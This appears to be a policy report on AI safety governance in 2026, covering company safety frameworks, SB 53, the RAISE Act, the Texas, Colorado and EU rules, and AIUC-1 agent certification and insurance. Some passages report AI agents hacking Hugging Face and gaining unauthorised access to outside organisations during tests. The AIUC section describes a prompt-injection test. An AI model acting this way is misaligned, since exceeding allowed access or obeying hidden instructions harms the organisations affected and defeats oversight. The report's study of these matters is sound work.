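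The dispute reached a wider audience in November 2026, as Anthropic prepared to go public. *The MisAnthropic Statement*, an open statement published on 18 November, accused the company of using "safety branding" to attract investors and employees while it "quietly weakened its safety pledges", and concluded that Anthropic was "not a safe AI company". The non-profit Center for AI Safety announced in *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) that it had also signed the statement.

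"Quietly" is unfair to the February revision, which Anthropic announced with a long explanation, but it better fits the May 2025 change to a footnote. The signatories were an unusual mix, including Nate Soares, whose institute wants to halt the race to superintelligence, and Guillaume Verdon, a leading advocate of faster AI development, whom Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, identified by the online name Beff Jezos. The two would probably disagree about when a company should pause, but they could agree that Anthropic's reputation exceeded its commitments. Some signatories, such as xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin, also had business interests in AI.

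Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had already defended the company's record in October, saying it had held back its Mythos model for four months, according to *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026). On 30 November, twelve days after the statement, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed principles for legislation and described Anthropic's voluntary actions. Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model* (2026), quoting TechCrunch, reported that Anthropic had postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its safeguards. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) also described a delay in training, but *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) described a pause in general release.

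Anthropic can evidently slow down without a binding commitment to do so. It had clarified in April that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit. A delay is usually a stronger signal than a promise because the company loses time and perhaps sales. But Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reported that the company's shares rose on the news, so investors may have thought the delay would cost little or help Anthropic's reputation. Outsiders also learn little from a voluntary delay about what the company would do if stopping threatened its survival.

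### The case for flexible frameworks

Karnofsky makes the best case for frameworks that companies can revise. He argues that a framework can be useful even if it can be broken, because a company that has publicly described a safe standard will work hard to avoid the embarrassment of missing it. Anthropic's level 3 protections are the main example. To block help with chemical and biological weapons, the company needed classifiers, programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers. Researchers had to build them, engineers had to fit them into products, and other staff had to deal with customers whose harmless requests the classifiers blocked. Karnofsky believes that Anthropic would not have achieved the same protection without something like its policy.

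Rigid promises can also direct effort to the wrong place. Anthropic's policy emphasised the theft of model weights, and Karnofsky worries that the company neglected duller security work as a result. When staff think a rule is unreasonable, they may satisfy its wording and ignore its purpose. The 2023 policy was written for chatbots, and within three years companies with such policies were selling agents that could use computers and carry out long tasks. A company that could never amend its framework would have to write very cautious promises or keep following outdated ones.

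Williams and Freund reach a similar conclusion by considering Anthropic's alternatives. The company could have kept the commitment and either fallen behind when it had to pause or used the exception, with a strong incentive to argue that its models added little to the existing danger. They think it was better to drop the commitment openly and publish more about the risks, including those of models that only employees can use.

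The evidence for flexibility is still thin. Most of it comes from Anthropic and from Karnofsky, who is unsure whether the work on classifiers was worth the effort. Anthropic built the classifiers while many people, including some of its staff, thought its commitments were binding, so that success doesn't show that openly non-binding goals would motivate a company as well. By April 2026 Anthropic had met two goals from its new roadmap, launching some security research projects and completing an internal report, but both are easier than stopping a profitable model.

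The argument for flexibility is more convincing for test methods, which become outdated, than for the decision to stop, where the company's commercial interest is strongest. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could have committed to minimum spending on its safety goals, or to board approval before releasing models above a certain capability. A company could also let an outside body veto changes that weaken its policy, while leaving staff free to improve the tests. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to approve the outside reviewers of its risk reports, but the announced changes did not include a veto over the policy.

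## How laws give force to voluntary texts

Anthropic could drop its pause commitment in February 2026 without anyone's permission because the commitment was voluntary. A legislature can give a voluntary text more force without writing any of it. California and New York have passed laws that make large AI developers publish safety frameworks and follow them. Texas protects some companies that use a recognised framework, and Colorado once planned to do the same. The European Union presumes that companies meet parts of its AI Act if they follow certain standards, and it lets developers of general-purpose models rely on a code of practice to show compliance.

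### A duty to follow your own framework

California enacted the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, better known as SB 53, on 29 September 2025, according to AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* describes it as the first state statute specifically on the safety and transparency of frontier AI. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that December. The law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that she signed the final version on 27 March 2026.

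Both laws set the threshold for a frontier model at 10^26 computing operations used in training. According to the National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026), New York first defined covered developers by their spending on computing, but agreed to use a revenue threshold instead and to lower the penalties.

| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) |
|---|---|---|
| In force from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
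| Heaviest duties fall on | Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million | The same |
| Framework | Publish and follow it | Publish and follow it |
| Reports of serious incidents | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Within 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| Enforcement | Attorney general | Attorney general and Department of Financial Services |

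A framework under California's SB 53 must describe how the developer sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, what protections it applies, how it uses outside assessors, how it secures model weights, and how it manages risks from models that only its own staff use. It must also describe how the developer takes account of national and international standards. The developer decides what to write on each topic. One developer might promise to withhold any model that could help a novice make a biological weapon. Another might describe a review by its executives without saying what would lead them to withhold a model. SB 53 requires both developers to follow their frameworks, but only the first has made a promise that would restrict it much.

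SB 53 also lets a company change its framework. According to PolicyRisk, a site that summarises legislation, a large developer must review its framework every year and publish any material change, with a short reason, within 30 days. Anthropic's 2023 policy was stricter, since it required the company to publish changes before they took effect. SB 53 still creates a public record, so a company can't weaken a rule and later deny that the old one existed.

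A company can also choose which of its documents the legal duty covers. In December 2025 Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy SB 53 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary text. When it revised the scaling policy two months later, the framework it had to follow by law therefore did not automatically change.

### Who enforces SB 53

SB 53 does not require an outside audit. California learns about problems mainly from companies' incident reports, confidential summaries of their internal risk assessments, and employees, whom the law protects if they report a danger. Only the attorney general can sue for penalties. The law also prohibits large developers from misstating their compliance with their own frameworks, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith.

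The penalties are small for companies of this size. A developer that fails to comply with its own framework can owe up to $1 million, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. That is 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest company in the top tier. The cap applies to each violation, so a long series of breaches could cost much more, depending on how a court counts them. According to another analysis by the Legislature, lawmakers softened the bill by cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million, limiting some categories of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm, and dropping the requirement that companies publish risk assessments of internal models.

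The first public accusation under SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. Nolan (2026) reported in February that a watchdog group believed OpenAI had broken the law when it released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied. To win such a case, the attorney general would have to convince a court that OpenAI had misread its own framework. A vague framework makes this harder, so SB 53, like the federal law on deception, gives companies a reason to write vaguely.

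California has since investigated OpenAI over other events. In the summer of 2026, during a test that went wrong, an OpenAI agent hacked Hugging Face, a platform where programmers share AI models. The California Attorney General's Office opened a formal investigation into the hack in August, and its *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) announced a subpoena to OpenAI at the end of September.

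The lawsuit followed in mid-November. In *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026), Attorney General Rob Bonta accused OpenAI of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) adds that Bonta accused the company of stonewalling the state's investigations. *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit* (Scripps News, 2026) also mentions deceptive safety claims. Public nuisance is a centuries-old doctrine, so California did not need a frontier AI law for that part of the case. A developer's legal exposure in California can therefore be much greater than SB 53's penalties suggest.

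New York's law may eventually go further than California's. According to the law firm Davis Polk, it imposes a similar duty to implement, publish and adhere to a framework. But Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that the amended act also gives the Department of Financial Services, which already regulates New York's banks and insurers, broad authority to write rules. If the department used that authority to specify what a framework must contain, developers would have less freedom to set themselves easy targets.

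### Texas and the NIST defence

A safe harbour is a legal provision that protects an organisation from liability if it followed a named framework. The Texas Legislature's *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*, in force since January 2026, contains one that refers to NIST. The act forbids companies from developing or deploying AI with certain intentions, such as encouraging self-harm or unlawfully discriminating against people.

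Only the attorney general can enforce these prohibitions, though licensing agencies can add some sanctions. People who suffer harm cannot sue under the act. The attorney general must first give the company 60 days to correct the problem. A company that fails to do so owes $10,000 to $12,000 for each violation it could have corrected and $80,000 to $200,000 for each one it couldn't. A continuing violation costs $2,000 to $40,000 a day.

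Lawyers often describe the safe harbour as protection for any company that follows NIST's guidance. DLA Piper (2025), for example, presented substantial compliance with NIST's Generative AI Profile, a companion to the AI Risk Management Framework, as a defence in its own right. The statute's wording is narrower. A company escapes liability if it discovers its own violation in one of these ways:

- feedback from a developer, a deployer or anyone else who believes a violation has occurred
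- testing, including attempts to provoke bad behaviour
- following guidelines from state agencies
- an internal review, if the company substantially complies with NIST's profile or another recognised framework

NIST's text matters only for the internal review. Suppose an employee of a software company deliberately sets a tool for screening tenants to reject applicants of one religion. If the company follows NIST's profile and finds the setting in its own review, it has a defence. If it misses the setting and investigators find it, following the profile doesn't help, at least on a literal reading. A company that didn't follow the profile but found the same problem by testing would be protected. The provision does not require the company to fix what it finds, though the 60-day rule gives it a good reason to.

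Nobody checks compliance with the profile in advance, and NIST does not certify it. A company would therefore have to show a court its records and argue that they demonstrate "substantial" compliance, a term the act does not define. A court might also adopt the broader reading, which would make those records more valuable.

The Texan defence depends on the most recent version of the NIST profile, so a federal agency can change the defence's conditions without a vote in Texas. The act also accepts any other "nationally or internationally recognized" framework, but does not specify who must recognise it. ISO/IEC 42001 would surely qualify. A start-up's standard probably would not, but its author could argue that it did after signing up enough well-known customers.

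### What happened to Colorado's defence

Colorado's AI Act of 2024 gave NIST and ISO texts a larger role. The act required companies to use reasonable care to protect people from discrimination by AI systems that make important decisions, such as those about jobs or loans. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) explains that a company using such a system could show reasonable care by running a risk management programme consistent with NIST's framework. The act also named ISO/IEC 42001 as an alternative.

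The act separately provided an affirmative defence, under which the accused company had to prove that it had found and corrected a violation and had also followed NIST's framework, ISO/IEC 42001 or a substantially equivalent text. Unlike the Texan provision, this defence clearly required both.

No company ever used the defence, because Colorado postponed the act from February to June 2026 and then replaced it before it took effect. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* reports that a working group set up by the governor proposed a new text in mid-March, which the legislature adopted almost word for word. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), Governor Jared Polis signed it on 14 May. The new law takes effect on 1 January 2027, unless a legal challenge by xAI delays it.

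The rewrite removed almost all of the role that outside standards had in the law. LawFuel reports that legislators dropped the mandatory risk programmes aligned with NIST or ISO/IEC 42001. They also cut the duty of reasonable care and the annual impact assessments. Byte Back (2026) adds that legislators replaced the affirmative defence with a 60-day period, run by the attorney general, in which companies can correct violations. Whatever framework they follow, companies must now tell consumers about automated decisions and document the tools that materially influence those decisions.

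Losing the defence matters less because the duty it protected companies against has also gone. But a company that paid for an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate with Colorado in mind now has a certificate with less legal value, even though ISO did not change the standard. The standard's legal force in Colorado came only from the legislature, which could remove it.

### Presumption and self-assessment in Europe

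Since 1985, many EU product laws have stated only essential requirements and left the technical detail to standards. The AI Act follows this model. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 40* reproduces the relevant provision, under which a harmonised standard cited in the Official Journal gives a presumption of conformity only "to the extent that" it covers the legal requirements. EN 18286, the only AI Act standard cited so far, covers quality management. A company that followed it when making a hiring tool would still have to show in other ways that the tool is accurate and that people can oversee it.

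Companies don't have to use harmonised standards, but a company that follows a cited standard can point to the standard's clauses when an inspector asks why it chose a certain procedure. A company that invented its own procedure has to explain why that procedure is good enough. This convenience often makes a voluntary text the normal way to comply.

A company can gain a presumption of conformity without being checked by an outsider. For seven of the eight areas in the AI Act's main list of high-risk uses, including critical infrastructure, education, employment, credit, policing, migration and the courts, Article 43 has providers follow a procedure called internal control, which involves no notified body, or outside assessor (reproduced in SpringLex, 2024).

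*Annex VI* sets out the procedure. The provider verifies that its quality management system meets Article 17. It examines its own technical documentation to assess whether the AI system meets the legal requirements. It then checks that its design process and its plan for monitoring the system after sale match that documentation. If satisfied, it signs a declaration of conformity and attaches the CE mark, which also appears on toys and kettles sold in Europe.

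A company that sells software for ranking job applicants can therefore complete every step without review by an outside assessor. It may have followed a standard that a European committee spent years writing, but only the company itself attests to that. Buyers who see the CE mark might easily assume that an outside assessor has checked.

According to the law's preamble, legislators limited outside assessment in the first phase because professional certifiers had experience with product safety but little with AI. Once the duties start to apply, in December 2027 for most of these uses, national authorities will be able to demand the documentation and fine providers that break the rules up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. This makes self-attestation more credible than an unsupported claim on a website, provided the authorities have enough staff to check some of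 the documentation.

The remaining area is biometric systems, such as those that recognise faces. According to SpringLex's *Article 43 Conformity assessment*, their providers may choose between internal control and a notified body only if they have applied harmonised standards or the Commission's common specifications. Otherwise, they must use a notified body.

The AI Act applies the same idea to AI inside regulated products. Some product laws, including the one on toys, let a manufacturer avoid outside assessment if it applies harmonised standards. A manufacturer whose product contains high-risk AI can keep that option only if it also applies harmonised standards or common specifications that cover all the AI Act's requirements for such systems. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* reworded this condition in July 2026 but kept it. Most of those standards don't exist yet. When they do, companies will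 have a strong reason to adopt them, because they will save the cost of a notified body, the outside assessor. But there will then be no outside assessor who might notice that a company has applied the standards badly.

### When a private text becomes part of the law

In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), the EU's Court of Justice had to decide how citation in the Official Journal affects the legal status of a text that a private committee wrote. A builder had sued its stone supplier after cracks appeared in a youth centre in Dublin. The builder blamed the stone beneath the floors, which contained pyrite, a mineral that can swell when damp. Ireland's Supreme Court asked the Court of Justice how to interpret the harmonised standard for the stone.

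The Court of Justice interprets EU law, and CEN is a private association, so the Court first had to decide whether it could interpret the standard. It ruled that it could because the standard formed part of EU law. The Commission had requested the standard under a directive and published its reference, and the standard had legal effects. If two companies now disagree about a clause in EN 18286, the Court may have the final say on what the clause means, rather than the committee that wrote it.

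The directive presumed that stone made to the standard was fit for use, but in the same judgment the court held that this presumption did not decide whether the supplier had met its obligations under Irish sales law. An AI company could similarly follow every relevant standard, satisfy the authorities enforcing the AI Act and still lose a contract case to a customer whose software didn't work.

*Public.Resource.Org* (2024) was about public access to such texts. Two non-profits had asked the Commission for copies of four harmonised standards, mostly on toy safety. The Commission refused in order to protect the standards bodies' commercial interests, and a lower EU court upheld the refusal. The Court of Justice overturned that ruling, reasoning that people need to be able to learn what the law requires of them and to check whether a product they buy complies.

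The court did not decide whether copyright can protect harmonised standards, so standards bodies may still sell them. But a privately produced text becomes subject to public obligations once a legislature relies on it. American safe harbours don't give the public the same right of access. If Colorado's first law had taken effect, anyone who wanted to know what the ISO version of the defence required might have had to buy the standard.

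### The code of practice for general-purpose AI

The AI Act also regulates general-purpose models, but the Commission has not requested harmonised standards for them. The Act instead required the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, to help produce a code of practice. Independent experts led the drafting, which started in autumn 2024 and involved nearly 1,000 participants from companies, universities, civil society and governments. The experts published three drafts before the final version of July 2025. Model developers had separate workshops with them, an advantage that campaign groups criticised.

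The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to models advanced enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risks, such as help with biological weapons or loss of human control. Signatories must write a safety framework, evaluate their models, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. They set their own criteria for acceptable risk, as they do in California, but must send the framework and their reports on each model to the AI Office. A regulator therefore sees the reasoning behind a release and can object to it.

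Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* names Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the code's signatories. Microsoft also signed, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign any part of the code. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, argued in July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act.

The law still applies to Meta, which refused to sign the code. A developer that doesn't sign has to show the AI Office that it meets the same duties by other adequate means. Signatories can use the code to show this, and the Commission promised them a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty. If the Commission fines a signatory, it must take the company's commitments under the code into account when setting the amount.

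Signing a code does not create a presumption of conformity, and the preamble to the July 2026 regulation describes the codes' legal effect as limited. The regulation also removed the Commission's power to approve a code by an implementing act, a binding decision that could have given the code general validity across the EU. The Commission must now publish its assessment of whether a code is adequate. Signatories and non-signatories may still measure themselves against the code, because it is the most detailed account of what the AI Office has accepted.

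### How the AI Office has used its powers

For the code's first year, until 2 August 2026, the AI Office could not fine anyone under the rules for general-purpose models. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* lists what the Commission can now do. It can demand information, obtain access to a model for testing, require a developer to reduce risks, and restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of $20 billion, 3% is $600 million, which is 600 times the maximum fine for one violation of SB 53.

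Developers have longer to comply, generally until August 2027, for models they put on the market before August 2025, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). This exception matters less as newer models replace the old ones.

The Commission described informal discussions as its first choice and formal powers as a fallback, but it used those powers quickly. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers before the AI Office, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the first formal requests went out on 24 August. Mätzler thought they showed that the office expected companies to have signed the code by then or to be complying with its chapters another way. Developers of the most advanced models received extra questions about systemic risk.

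According to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026), the Commission sent requests to more than 30 companies, which it did not name. The requests mostly concerned safety and copyright, and are a preliminary step that may lead to a formal investigation.

The summer's hacking incidents, including OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face, soon made the issue more serious. Anthropic had also disclosed that its models gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during tests. On 11 September, the Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters that it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and that in extreme cases the Commission could recall models (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

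In October, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, disclosed requests about security, external evaluation and the monitoring of model use. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), summarising a Euronews report, identifies OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients and says the AI Office had found their voluntarily disclosed documents insufficient. Both companies had signed the code. This evidently did not spare them from questions, though it may have helped the office know what to ask for.

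Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents. One likely difficulty is that the Act applies to providers that place general-purpose models on the EU market, wherever those providers are based, according to Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the law, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). A model that escapes during an internal test may not be on any market yet. The code asks signatories to manage risks throughout a model's life, but its provisions for any period the law doesn't cover may be only voluntary promises.

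The office's capacity is also limited. Before the powers took effect, an Agence Europe headline reported that 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. The office can draw on a panel of 60 independent experts and on tools for complaints and whistleblowers, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The rules for testing models and imposing fines, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, came into force on 10 August.

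### Who is making the rules?

Critics object that if a law only requires a company to follow a text the company wrote, the company in effect writes its own legal duties. Such a law could also reward companies for promising less, because a developer with an ambitious framework runs a greater risk of being penalized for falling short than one with a modest framework.

Companies also influence the laws. The New York Law Journal (2025) describes technology companies pressing their views aggressively before Hochul softened the RAISE Act. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* adds that Hochul reportedly threatened to veto the bill or replace it entirely with California's text, and that the bill's sponsor, Alex Bores, saved several provisions in a compromise. California's legislature had already weakened SB 53, so its concessions became the starting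 point for New York's negotiations.

Supporters reply that detailed rules would be out of date by the time they took effect. Developers release new models every few months, whereas a statute can take years to pass and longer to amend. If legislators had written tests into law in 2023, those tests would have suited chatbots, not agents that can break into other companies' computers. Even the threshold of 10^26 operations may become outdated, because better training methods let developers build equally capable models with less computing. SB 53 therefore requires California's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the law's definitions every year from 2027, although the legislature would still have to adopt them.

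As with the companies' own frameworks, flexibility is most justified for test methods and numerical thresholds. Deadlines for reporting incidents and inspectors' rights to examine models don't become outdated when models improve. A law could also require every framework to state when the company will stop, and let the company's engineers choose the tests.

Public authorities can also provide flexible rules. New York's Department of Financial Services will be able to revise its rules without waiting for the legislature, and the European Commission can declare a code inadequate. Both approaches require officials who understand frontier models well enough to disagree with their developers.

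Congress may take over AI regulation from the states. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported in September that Senate negotiators wanted to impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models. That power would not depend on what a developer had written in its own framework. But the draft would also override state AI laws, so SB 53 and the RAISE Act could lose their force much as Colorado's safe harbour did.

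## How buyers, insurers, auditors and stock exchanges impose private standards

A company can find a private standard hard to refuse even if no law requires it. A large customer may buy only from certified suppliers, an insurer may insure only companies that pass its tests, and a stock exchange may set conditions for listing shares. A company that refuses goes without the sale, the insurance or the listing, and it runs out of alternatives if enough of these institutions require the same standard.

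AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, has spread in this way since 2025. An agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as refunding a customer, as well as answering questions. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up, wrote the standard and also sells insurance for agents that pass.

### What AIUC-1 requires

When AIUC launched, it planned to provide standards, audits and liability cover together (Fortune, 2025). Its founders include Rune Kvist, an early Anthropic employee, and Rajiv Dattani, METR's former chief operating officer. The audit firm Schellman (2026) lists the law firm Orrick, the Cloud Security Alliance, the research organisation MITRE and more than 60 security leaders as contributors to the standard. These contributors had a chance to catch mistakes, but no national delegations voted on the text.

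AIUC-1 has more than 50 controls in six areas, according to Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*: security, safety, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and society. Many concern the agent itself, whereas ISO/IEC 42001 covers the management system around it. As worded in CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1*, the standard requires a company to have an alert system that flags high-risk outputs for human review, and to appoint third parties to test at least every three months whether the agent produces offensive content, high-risk advice or deception.

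Zeltser warns that documents alone can satisfy a requirement in AIUC-1's safety and society areas, which involve more judgement. AIUC-1 also doesn't define "AI agent", so the supplier decides which of its products to submit, and with which tools and data. A software company could certify a simple agent that looks up orders and leave out the one that issues refunds. Its website might then advertise "AIUC-1 certified agents" without mentioning that the refund agent isn't certified.

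### Tests, audits and retests

According to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association for cloud computing, certification takes four to eight weeks. AIUC's staff first look for gaps between the supplier's practices and the standard, and help close them. The agent then goes through technical tests for problems such as leaked data, unsafe use of tools and harmful answers. Finally, an auditor examines the evidence and decides whether the supplier meets the standard.

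The technical tests are adversarial, meaning testers try to make the agent misbehave. In a prompt injection, for example, a tester might hide an instruction in an email to see whether an agent reading it forwards a customer's file. AI News' *ElevenLabs Introduces AI Agent Insurance for Enterprise Voice AI Deployment* reports that certification requires more than 5,000 simulated attacks.

AIUC repeats the technical tests every quarter between annual audits, which suits agents because they change often. But Zeltser notes that the certificate reflects only the annual audit, and advises buyers to ask for the latest retest results. A hospital that checks only the certificate's date could miss an agent's poor results in last month's tests.

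AIUC also updates the standard every quarter, far more often than ISO and IEC revise theirs. A certified supplier can't weaken the rules on its own, which is an advantage over the safety frameworks that AI developers write for themselves, but AIUC can weaken them without a vote of other organisations.

Outside bodies have less control over auditors under AIUC-1 than under ISO/IEC 42001. ANAB, an American body that does not certify companies itself, accredits the audit firm Sensiba for ISO/IEC 42001. Sensiba's provisional accreditation for AIUC-1 comes from AIUC, which also issues the certificates.

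### How the certificate spreads

Holders of the AIUC-1 certificate include ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices, and, according to PowerToFly's *AIUC-1 explained*, the programming tool Cursor. Fieldguide (2026), which sells software to auditors, announced that it was the first company in its category to gain the certificate, after an audit by Schellman. The accounting firm KPMG announced that it was the first of the Big Four to gain it. Being first is a selling point only while competitors lack the certificate. Once most of them have it, buyers may start asking the remaining suppliers why they lack it.

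Other organisations have made it easier for buyers to ask for the certificate. The Cloud Security Alliance lets certified companies add an AIUC-1 mark to their entries in its registry of cloud providers, which buyers can consult. In September 2026 Credo AI built the standard into software that companies use to manage their AI. BSI, the United Kingdom's national standards body, sells audits for the scheme, which it advertises in *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*. A buyer who knows BSI from its work on ISO standards could easily assume that AIUC-1 went through a similar process.

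Most of the evidence for AIUC-1's influence comes from companies that sell the certificate, hold it or audit against it. For instance, *AIUC-1 Certification*, which explains the certificate's value to buyers, appears on the website of Fin, a customer-service agent that is certified. Zeltser says the clearest reason for a supplier to seek certification is that buyers ask for it, but also discusses what a supplier might gain when they don't. That suggests many suppliers could still refuse AIUC-1 without losing much business.

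### Insurance for agents

In February 2026 ElevenLabs obtained what AIUC called the world's first insurance policy for an AI agent. According to TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026), the policy covers leaked data and financial losses from hallucinations (false statements that an AI system presents as fact). Traditional insurers back the policy, and companies qualify for this cover by getting certified to AIUC-1.

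Insurers normally set prices using records of past claims. Motor insurers have decades of accident data, but nobody has comparable records for AI agents, so insurers have to use test results instead. If the results predict losses reasonably well, a supplier with a safer agent can pay a lower premium. A customer's risk manager can approve a purchase knowing that an insurer may pay if the agent gives a caller the wrong price.

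The arrangement also creates a conflict of interest. AIUC writes the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates, accredits the auditors and sells the insurance. Each new certificate brings it a potential insurance customer, and a stricter standard would mean fewer certificates. Zeltser cites Zack Korman's argument that there are conflicts at every step. Zeltser also compares AIUC to the credit rating agencies that were paid by the companies that wanted good ratings, and whose inflated ratings contributed to the 2008 financial crisis.

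AIUC's founders reply that an insurer has a reason to be strict that a rating agency lacked, because AIUC loses money if certified agents cause expensive accidents. Kvist also told Fortune that insurers have often improved safety. Underwriters' Laboratories, which tests electrical appliances, grew out of the insurance industry, and car insurers developed crash tests.

How convincing this is depends on who pays the claims. Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* reports that a partner insurer carries much of the risk, while AIUC earns a commission on the policies, plus a contingent commission that depends on how they perform.

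Suppose, using invented figures, that a supplier pays $100,000 a year for cover, of which AIUC receives $15,000, plus another $5,000 if claims stay low. If AIUC certifies a weak agent that then causes a $1 million loss, and the insurer bears the whole loss, AIUC misses the $5,000 but keeps the $15,000. It would have earned less if it had failed the agent and lost the policy. Over time, the insurer could demand stricter tests or stop working with AIUC, so the founders' argument still has some merit, but much of the pressure to certify carefully has to come from the insurer.

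Even an insurer that carried the whole risk would care mainly about losses it had to pay. It would have little reason to test for harms the policy doesn't cover, or for harms whose victims are unlikely to claim. For example, an AI agent might give slightly worse advice to people who write in poor English, without any of them noticing.

The historical examples also differ from AIUC in who chooses what is tested and who sells the insurance. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which crash-tests cars in the United States, is a non-profit funded by many insurers. It usually buys the cars from dealers and doesn't sell insurance itself. Under AIUC-1, the supplier chooses the auditor and which agent is tested, and may later buy insurance from the company that ran the tests.

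### What accountants add

In October 2026 AIUC partnered with a much older organization, the American Institute of CPAs (AICPA), the professional body for American accountants. Their joint offering combines AIUC-1 certification with a SOC 2 examination, which produces the accountants' report on security controls that Delve's customers wanted (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, calls the offering a promising step. Desai runs Schellman, which sells this kind of work and was the first firm to audit against AIUC-1.

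The two assessments cover different weaknesses, so passing one is little evidence that a company would pass the other. In a SOC 2 examination, an accountant might check that former employees can no longer log in to a customer database. AIUC-1 adds tests of whether an agent with legitimate access to that database will reveal its contents in response to a stranger's cleverly worded request.

A new standard benefits from ties to an established profession. Many purchasing departments already ask for SOC 2 reports, so they can add AIUC-1 to an existing request. Only licensed accounting firms can issue SOC 2 reports, and they answer not just to the client and AIUC but also to state boards, which can revoke their licences. Journal of Accountancy's *A new frontier* makes the profession's own case for evaluating AI systems, stressing its licensing and its rules on objectivity and independence.

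The profession's rules haven't prevented problems with SOC 2 audits. Zeltser writes that promises of "fast and easy" audits have threatened the credibility of SOC reports, because audit firms compete for repeat business. According to CertPro, the AICPA planned to expand its oversight of peer reviews, in which accounting firms check each other's work, for SOC 2 examinations from June 2026. AIUC-1 is therefore relying on the credibility of SOC 2 reports while the profession is trying to repair it.

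An accounting licence also doesn't show that its holder understands AI. An accountant can confirm that AIUC ran 5,000 simulated attacks and recorded the results, but may not know whether they were the right attacks. Desai accepts that neither technical nor accounting expertise qualifies someone to assess every part of an AI system.

Desai adds that an evaluator's objectivity deserves scrutiny if it helped design the controls it reviews. AIUC comes close to this when its staff help a supplier fix gaps before AIUC tests the agent. An outside auditor reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because the auditor relies on AIUC for the technical results.

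### From questionnaire to contract

Buyers can impose a standard without understanding it in detail. Suppose a hospital group wants a chatbot from Tarn Systems, the fictional clinic supplier. The group's purchasing department sends a questionnaire that includes the question "Is your agent certified under AIUC-1?" Tarn can answer no, but it might then receive a lower score or face a longer security review. If a competitor has the certificate, the hospital group can save time by choosing the competitor.

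The hospital may then put Tarn's answer into the contract. One clause might oblige Tarn to keep its certificate for three years and report any lapse within a week. Another might let the hospital cancel and recover its costs. Tarn would then have a legal duty to the hospital to meet AIUC-1, even though the standard is still voluntary for everyone else. If the certification clause also covers Tarn's suppliers, the standard spreads to companies that have never dealt with the hospital.

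Large companies already buy in this way. Microsoft, for example, has asked some of its AI suppliers for ISO/IEC 42001 certificates.

In a well-documented public example from cybersecurity, many US Department of Defense contracts require companies to follow NIST's Special Publication 800-171, which sets out 110 security requirements for protecting sensitive government information. Contractors have had to assess themselves and report a score, from −203 to 110. In January 2021 the contractor MORSECORP reported 104. In July 2022 an outside consultant told the company that its true score was −142, but the company did not correct the figure until June 2023, three months after the government subpoenaed it.

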